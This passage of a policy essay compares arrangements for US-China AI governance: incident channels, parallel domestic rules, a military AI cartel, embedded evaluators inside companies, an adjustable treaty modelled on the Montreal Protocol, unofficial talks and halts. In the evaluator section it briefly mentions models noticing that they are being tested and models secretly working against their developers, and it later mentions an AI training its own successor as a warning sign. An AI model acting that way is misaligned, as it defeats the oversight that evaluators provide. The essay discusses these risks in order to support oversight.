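A warning system is possible even when private companies own the technology. Companies own most American nuclear power stations, yet the United States joined the international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. It can meet the convention's requirements because operators must tell the federal regulator about an emergency within an hour. Washington could adopt a similar rule for AI developers without China's consent.

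### What each government wants

Trump wants talks that don't slow American companies. He has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks.

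The administration also wants to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports.

China wants almost the opposite arrangement, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and the talks with Washington alongside it. A foreign ministry spokesman said so two days after the September announcement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China prefers the UN partly on principle and partly because it has supporters there, whereas in bilateral talks it has only its own vote. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the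 Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security, so Xi may be thinking of censorship as well as missiles when he says that AI must stay under human control.

Each side suspects that the other wants to slow it down. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Trump had called for AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they predicted tighter American controls. Washington did tighten its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The claim about Trump's motive is less plausible, because the American lead grew in 2026.

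The American suspicion that China is using the talks to hold American companies back has less to support it, because China has yet to ask for anything that would do so. Its official accounts of the September and November meetings call for coordination, human control and preventing misuse, but propose no cap on training or compute. American export controls, by contrast, are meant to hold Chinese companies back, and Bessent kept them off the agenda. That made the September agreement easier to reach, but it leaves China's main grievance about AI out of the talks.

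### Whether talking should come first

Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they don't restrain innovation in either country or change the balance between the two, and nobody can verify or enforce them. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. That is the right standard, but the measures have achieved little by it so far, because a channel that has no published rules or staff can't yet reduce much risk.

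Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for starting with such measures. It says "red lines" and limits on releasing models might come later, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. It proposes beginning with a few narrowly defined dangers that experts can treat as technical problems, and keeping export controls out of the same talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before they need to. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

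Confidence-building measures don't require inspectors or parity, and they let officials get to know each other. An American official who has met a Chinese counterpart ten times will find it easier to judge whether a message in a crisis is sincere.

However, the two countries' record with such measures is discouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. China has also suspended military and arms control talks in protest at American support for Taiwan. Some Chinese officials object to crisis lines altogether because they think the lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

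The countries also tried something similar for hacking in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets. They set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall began before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The talks may have helped for a while, but they didn't lead to stricter rules.

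Cold War history fits Brookings' sequence better, since the hotline came six weeks before the test ban and nine years before the first limits on missiles. But six weeks was too short for officials to have built trust by using the hotline. Any trust that existed in 1963 came more from the Cuban missile crisis.

Brookings is right that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other enough to restrict releases or training, but they can start preparing for AI incidents without more trust. Both governments could write down what counts as an incident, name the office that will answer messages about one, and run an exercise to see how long a message takes to arrive. Each could also require its own developers to report an incident within hours.

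## Arrangements suited to private developers and rapid change

People have proposed six arrangements for AI, which companies build and which changes within months. One of them, a rule that each government imposes on its own developers, needs no treaty. The same three questions apply to each arrangement: does it bind the companies, can its members update it within months, and would both Washington and Beijing accept it?

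The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House accepts that rapid change and private ownership are obstacles to agreement but calls them "frequently overstated". Armies adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now would cover uses that will take years to settle. Companies also develop AI for sale, so many of their standards and tests are already public, and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to those of a secret weapons programme. Hacking is again the main exception, because attackers can use a new model at once.

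### Parallel domestic rules

Washington and Beijing could each impose the same requirement on their own companies without signing an agreement. For example, both could require a developer to show, before releasing a model, that it won't help a user make a pathogen. China has regulated generative AI since 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that China has since updated its rules to cover "anthropomorphic" AI, which imitates people, and an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The United States has several state laws and a voluntary federal review, so both countries already have measures they could align.

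Trade gives companies a reason to want a common standard. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If Washington decides those models are unsafe, it will ban them, and Beijing may do the same to American ones. Shared safety guarantees could keep both markets open. But American companies have less to gain, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

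Neither government can hold the other to parallel rules, because neither has promised to keep them. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961 after an informal pause of almost three years, and Trump cancelled Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office. Still, each government can check the other's rules on released models by testing those models. Anyone can download Kimi or GLM and ask for help with a pathogen, and Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese models don't refuse such requests as reliably as American ones. Such tests don't cover the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

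Official talks could bring the two sets of rules closer. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026), published the day before the September meeting in New York, argues for such talks. Gewirtz and Sheehan accept that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but think they have plenty to discuss. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would consider the talks a success if each side could see what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears. Brookings wants the countries to exchange good practices without having to negotiate, through delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

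This agenda doesn't address the speed of development. The Center for American Progress didn't expect a treaty from the September meeting either, but it wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate that speed. According to Thorbecke, a Chinese social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Unlike a proposal to slow down, comparing safety tests would not add to that suspicion, so the modest agenda is the better place to start, even though it leaves the harder problem of speed for later.

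### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel". The cartel would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than limit AI itself. Inspectors could then tell a weapon from a delivery drone without seeing all of its software. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run military AI on dedicated chips and separate networks, and require it to give reasons that people can check. Members would also audit these systems and refuse advanced military AI to any country that didn't follow the rules.

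Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear technology. India had tested a bomb without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group kept it out of much of this trade until granting it an exemption in 2008. Members revise the group's guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. Because the guidelines are not a treaty, changes don't have to wait for ratification.

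Why would a company join? Vaynman and Volpe find three commercial reasons in older schemes:

- **Higher prices.** Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and major retailers insist on certification.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if their country had stayed out.
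- **Help from governments.** The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, uses customs and border controls that no diamond company could provide for itself.

Higher prices are a weak incentive in AI, because military contracts bring in little of the leading developers' revenue. The threat of exclusion is stronger, because a government can shut a developer out of much more than military sales, as Anthropic learned in 2026. A cartel would also need protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Defense Production Act lets the US government give that protection to some voluntary agreements.

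A more serious problem is that owners choose which weapons to watermark. An army could show inspectors its marked systems while secretly running an unmarked civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, citing Iran, which had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But inspectors in Iran could look for traces of uranium, and copying a model leaves no such physical evidence.

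Vaynman and Volpe admit that a cartel can work only if cheating brings no more than a small, short-lived advantage and the rules don't expose important company secrets. They wrote in September 2025, when China seemed to be catching up. Faster progress since then has made even a short lead more valuable.

The armed forces may be the hardest group to bring into such an arrangement. In February the Pentagon fought for fewer restrictions on its use of a commercial model. Ferguson reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes military software, wants the armed forces to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Separate chips and special checks would make that deadline much harder to meet.

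### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

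Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to finished models isn't enough. Testers who saw only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble started much earlier in development. Models may also notice that someone is testing them, and some risks depend on the company's own monitoring, which an outsider can't see. (Apollo Research sells its services as an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

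Both companies have started to let evaluators in:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six people |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
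| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can demand redactions, however, and it did so heavily in the November assessment of its research speed-up. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

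OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces four assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their own parts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

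Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

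SE Gyges rejects the whole approach. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. The main objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

A law could fix that. Ferguson's example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He quotes Andy Hall's four conditions for such schemes: independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and a regulator, insurer or court that gives the experts' judgments force. Evaluators at AI companies meet the first condition in part and don't yet meet the others. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a start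 toward meeting them.

Beijing could hardly rely on these reports as things stand. The companies choose the evaluators, and the evidence that would best support a finding is often what a company most wants to hide from competitors, including Chinese ones. Washington would trust an evaluator inside DeepSeek even less, because the Communist Party could dictate the report. A mixed international team would be more credible, but the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's two newest models would have denied every foreign member access to them.

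Evaluators can still help diplomacy more modestly. If a law required them to report a serious incident to their own government the same day, officials would have accurate information to send through the channel to Beijing.

### Agreements that members can adjust

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how governments can tighten limits on private industry without negotiating a new treaty each time. It originally required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. Five years later, members had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996, with a few exemptions. They used an adjustment clause that works like this:

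1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A member proposes a change at least six months before a meeting.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote decides, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries.
4. The change binds every member six months after the UN formally notifies them. Nobody has to ratify it.

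The clause covers only chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it and usually takes far longer:

| Change | Method | Agreed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End CFCs by 2000 | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| Add more chemicals and a fund for poorer countries | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 |
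| End CFCs by 1996 | Adjustment | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 |
| Add hydrofluorocarbons | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 |

An AI agreement could copy this division. The treaty would contain duties that don't go out of date, such as declaring large data centres and testing models before release. A standing technical body would choose the tests and set any limit on the size of training runs.

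It would have to work much faster than the ozone treaty, though. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a limit must fall by about 40 percent every six months to keep blocking that ability. A change under the Montreal clause takes at least a year to go from proposal to effect. In that year the compute needed falls to about a third, so the new limit would be nearly three times too high on the day it took effect. If algorithms improved three times as fast, it would be 23 times too high. If a body could act in two months, its limit would be only 1.2 times too high, or 1.7 times at the faster rate.

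An agreement between two countries is also hard to update, because either can block a change. The remedy is to have the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless *both* countries agree to stop it. This prevents one country from vetoing the reductions, but the schedule itself may turn out to be wrong.

American law leaves room for an AI agreement whose rules change quickly, though the changes might not become American law automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding law in the United States, partly because it doubted that Congress could give lawmaking power to an international body. But in 1990 Congress had already told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out schedule whenever the treaty's schedule became faster. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar instruction, once it had created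 one.

The Montreal Protocol also bound private companies. DuPont, which had built the Hanford reactors, was the world's largest CFC producer and resisted regulation for years. It supported international limits from 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A frontier AI developer has no such substitute to sell. China joined in 1991, after rich members had agreed to pay poorer members' costs of switching from CFCs. Beijing would probably want something comparable in return for limits on AI, and access to chips is the obvious thing to offer.

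Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is easier to detect than cheating on a limit on AI training, because air samples can reveal emissions of a banned gas but not a training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used air samples often taken in other countries.

Governments could build up to such a treaty in stages. The Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 convention that set no limits and mainly promised cooperation on research. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" could be a similar first step for AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026, as the Prime Minister's Office reports in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and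 incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States is likely to resist, since it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Principles alone also wouldn't bind companies. The ozone convention didn't bind them either, but governments added limits within three years, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, takes disease surveillance as the precedent instead of the nuclear hotline. A hotline suits weapons that belong to a few states, stay in known places and are controlled by a chain of command. Most AI risk is different because models spread through open markets. Yang reports that Chinese models rose from a small minority of OpenRouter's traffic in February to a majority in September. An early-warning system for AI would therefore need a standing group of technical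 staff as well as a line between Bessent and He Lifeng.

Public health already has such a system. International rules require countries to report a possible global emergency to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it. But the rules didn't make governments candid. China was slow to share information about the coronavirus in January 2020, and a country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travel. The United States has left the WHO. The best answer to concealment is to accept reports from other sources, as the WHO can. A company like Hugging Face could report an attack itself, even if the attacker's government stayed silent.

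### Unofficial talks

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They included Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb, helped organise the meeting and later ones. The participants spoke for themselves and met in private, but many knew officials at home who would listen to them.

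Scientists' ideas sometimes reached national leaders. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could replace some inspections under a test ban. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The 1963 treaty didn't use the detectors because it didn't ban underground tests. From 1964, American scientists also argued at such meetings that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still disagreed in 1967, and the two governments didn't limit those defences until 1972. Nobody can measure how much credit the scientists deserve.

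Unofficial dialogues on AI and joint work on verification by Chinese and Western researchers are the beginnings of something similar. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that much of the necessary expertise sits in companies, universities and think tanks, so governments must draw on it but make the decisions themselves. As an easy first step, it suggests asking for public comments before official talks, as Washington did for the Board of Trade.

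Company researchers are harder to bring together than the physicists were. Their employers compete, their knowledge is worth a great deal of money, and Beijing has advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. Critics in the 1960s complained that Soviet scientists came to Pugwash with official approval and repeated the official line, and Chinese participants face similar constraints. But because of that approval, when a Soviet scientist suggested an idea there, an American could guess that Moscow might consider it. Participants in unofficial talks can also discuss a model released only a week earlier, because they don't have to agree on a text.

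### Détente or a halt

Ferguson proposes two agreements. The leading companies would make a binding promise to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals and hostile states are certain to use them. The United States and China would negotiate a détente that included AI arms control, and use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading to others.

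A halt on releases would make some misuse harder, but it wouldn't stop companies from training stronger models or using them to speed up their own research. It would also hide the most advanced American models from Beijing, which now learns a good deal from public models. The plan to stop models from spreading has very little time. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took almost ten years from first proposal to signature. The plan would also require China to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models, one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

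A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would go further, banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cluster limit is so low because hidden clusters are hard to find. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24. These rules would rarely need updating, but they would outlaw the main business of every frontier developer.

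Ferguson thinks Beijing should agree to these arrangements, because China is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union refused nuclear limits that would have kept it behind, which suggests that China's position makes it less likely to agree. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so he wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. Washington could carry out such a threat through export controls, but Beijing responded to earlier controls by restricting its own mineral exports and campaigning to make chips at home, rather than making concessions.

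Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That is true if both governments think a race is dangerous enough and each expects the other to hold back. As of late 2026, Trump does not want to slow down, and China has not asked to.

Governments might accept a conditional halt more easily than an immediate one, because neither side would give up anything until an agreed warning sign appeared. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact of this kind, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't depend on trust. One possible sign would be an AI system that trained its own successor without human help. The developer would see the sign first and might have reasons not to report it, so the pact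 would need evaluators inside the companies with a legal duty to report what they find.

### The six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Does it bind the companies? | Can it change within months? | Would both governments accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel domestic rules | Yes, where each state passes a law. The US federal review is still voluntary. | Partly. Agencies can revise tests quickly, but Congress is slow. | Yes. Neither gives the other a veto or any access. |
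| AI cartel | Partly. Military sales are too small to tempt the leading developers. | Yes, if every member agrees, since changes need no ratification. | Doubtful. Both armed forces would have to use marked and separate systems. |
| Embedded evaluators | Not yet. Companies choose the evaluators and can end their access. | Yes. Some of the first assessments last only weeks or months. | Partly. Each could require them at home, but neither would rely on the other's. |
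| Adjustable agreement | Yes, once national law applies it. | Yes, if limits tighten automatically. No, if either side can block a change. | Not yet for limits on training. Duties to test and report are more likely. |
| Unofficial talks | No. Participants speak only for themselves. | Yes. Nobody has to agree on a text. | Yes. Both already tolerate them. |
| Détente or a halt | Yes, but only with new laws in both countries. | Partly. A full halt needs few updates, while a ban on "advanced" models needs many. | No. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing won't accept second place. |
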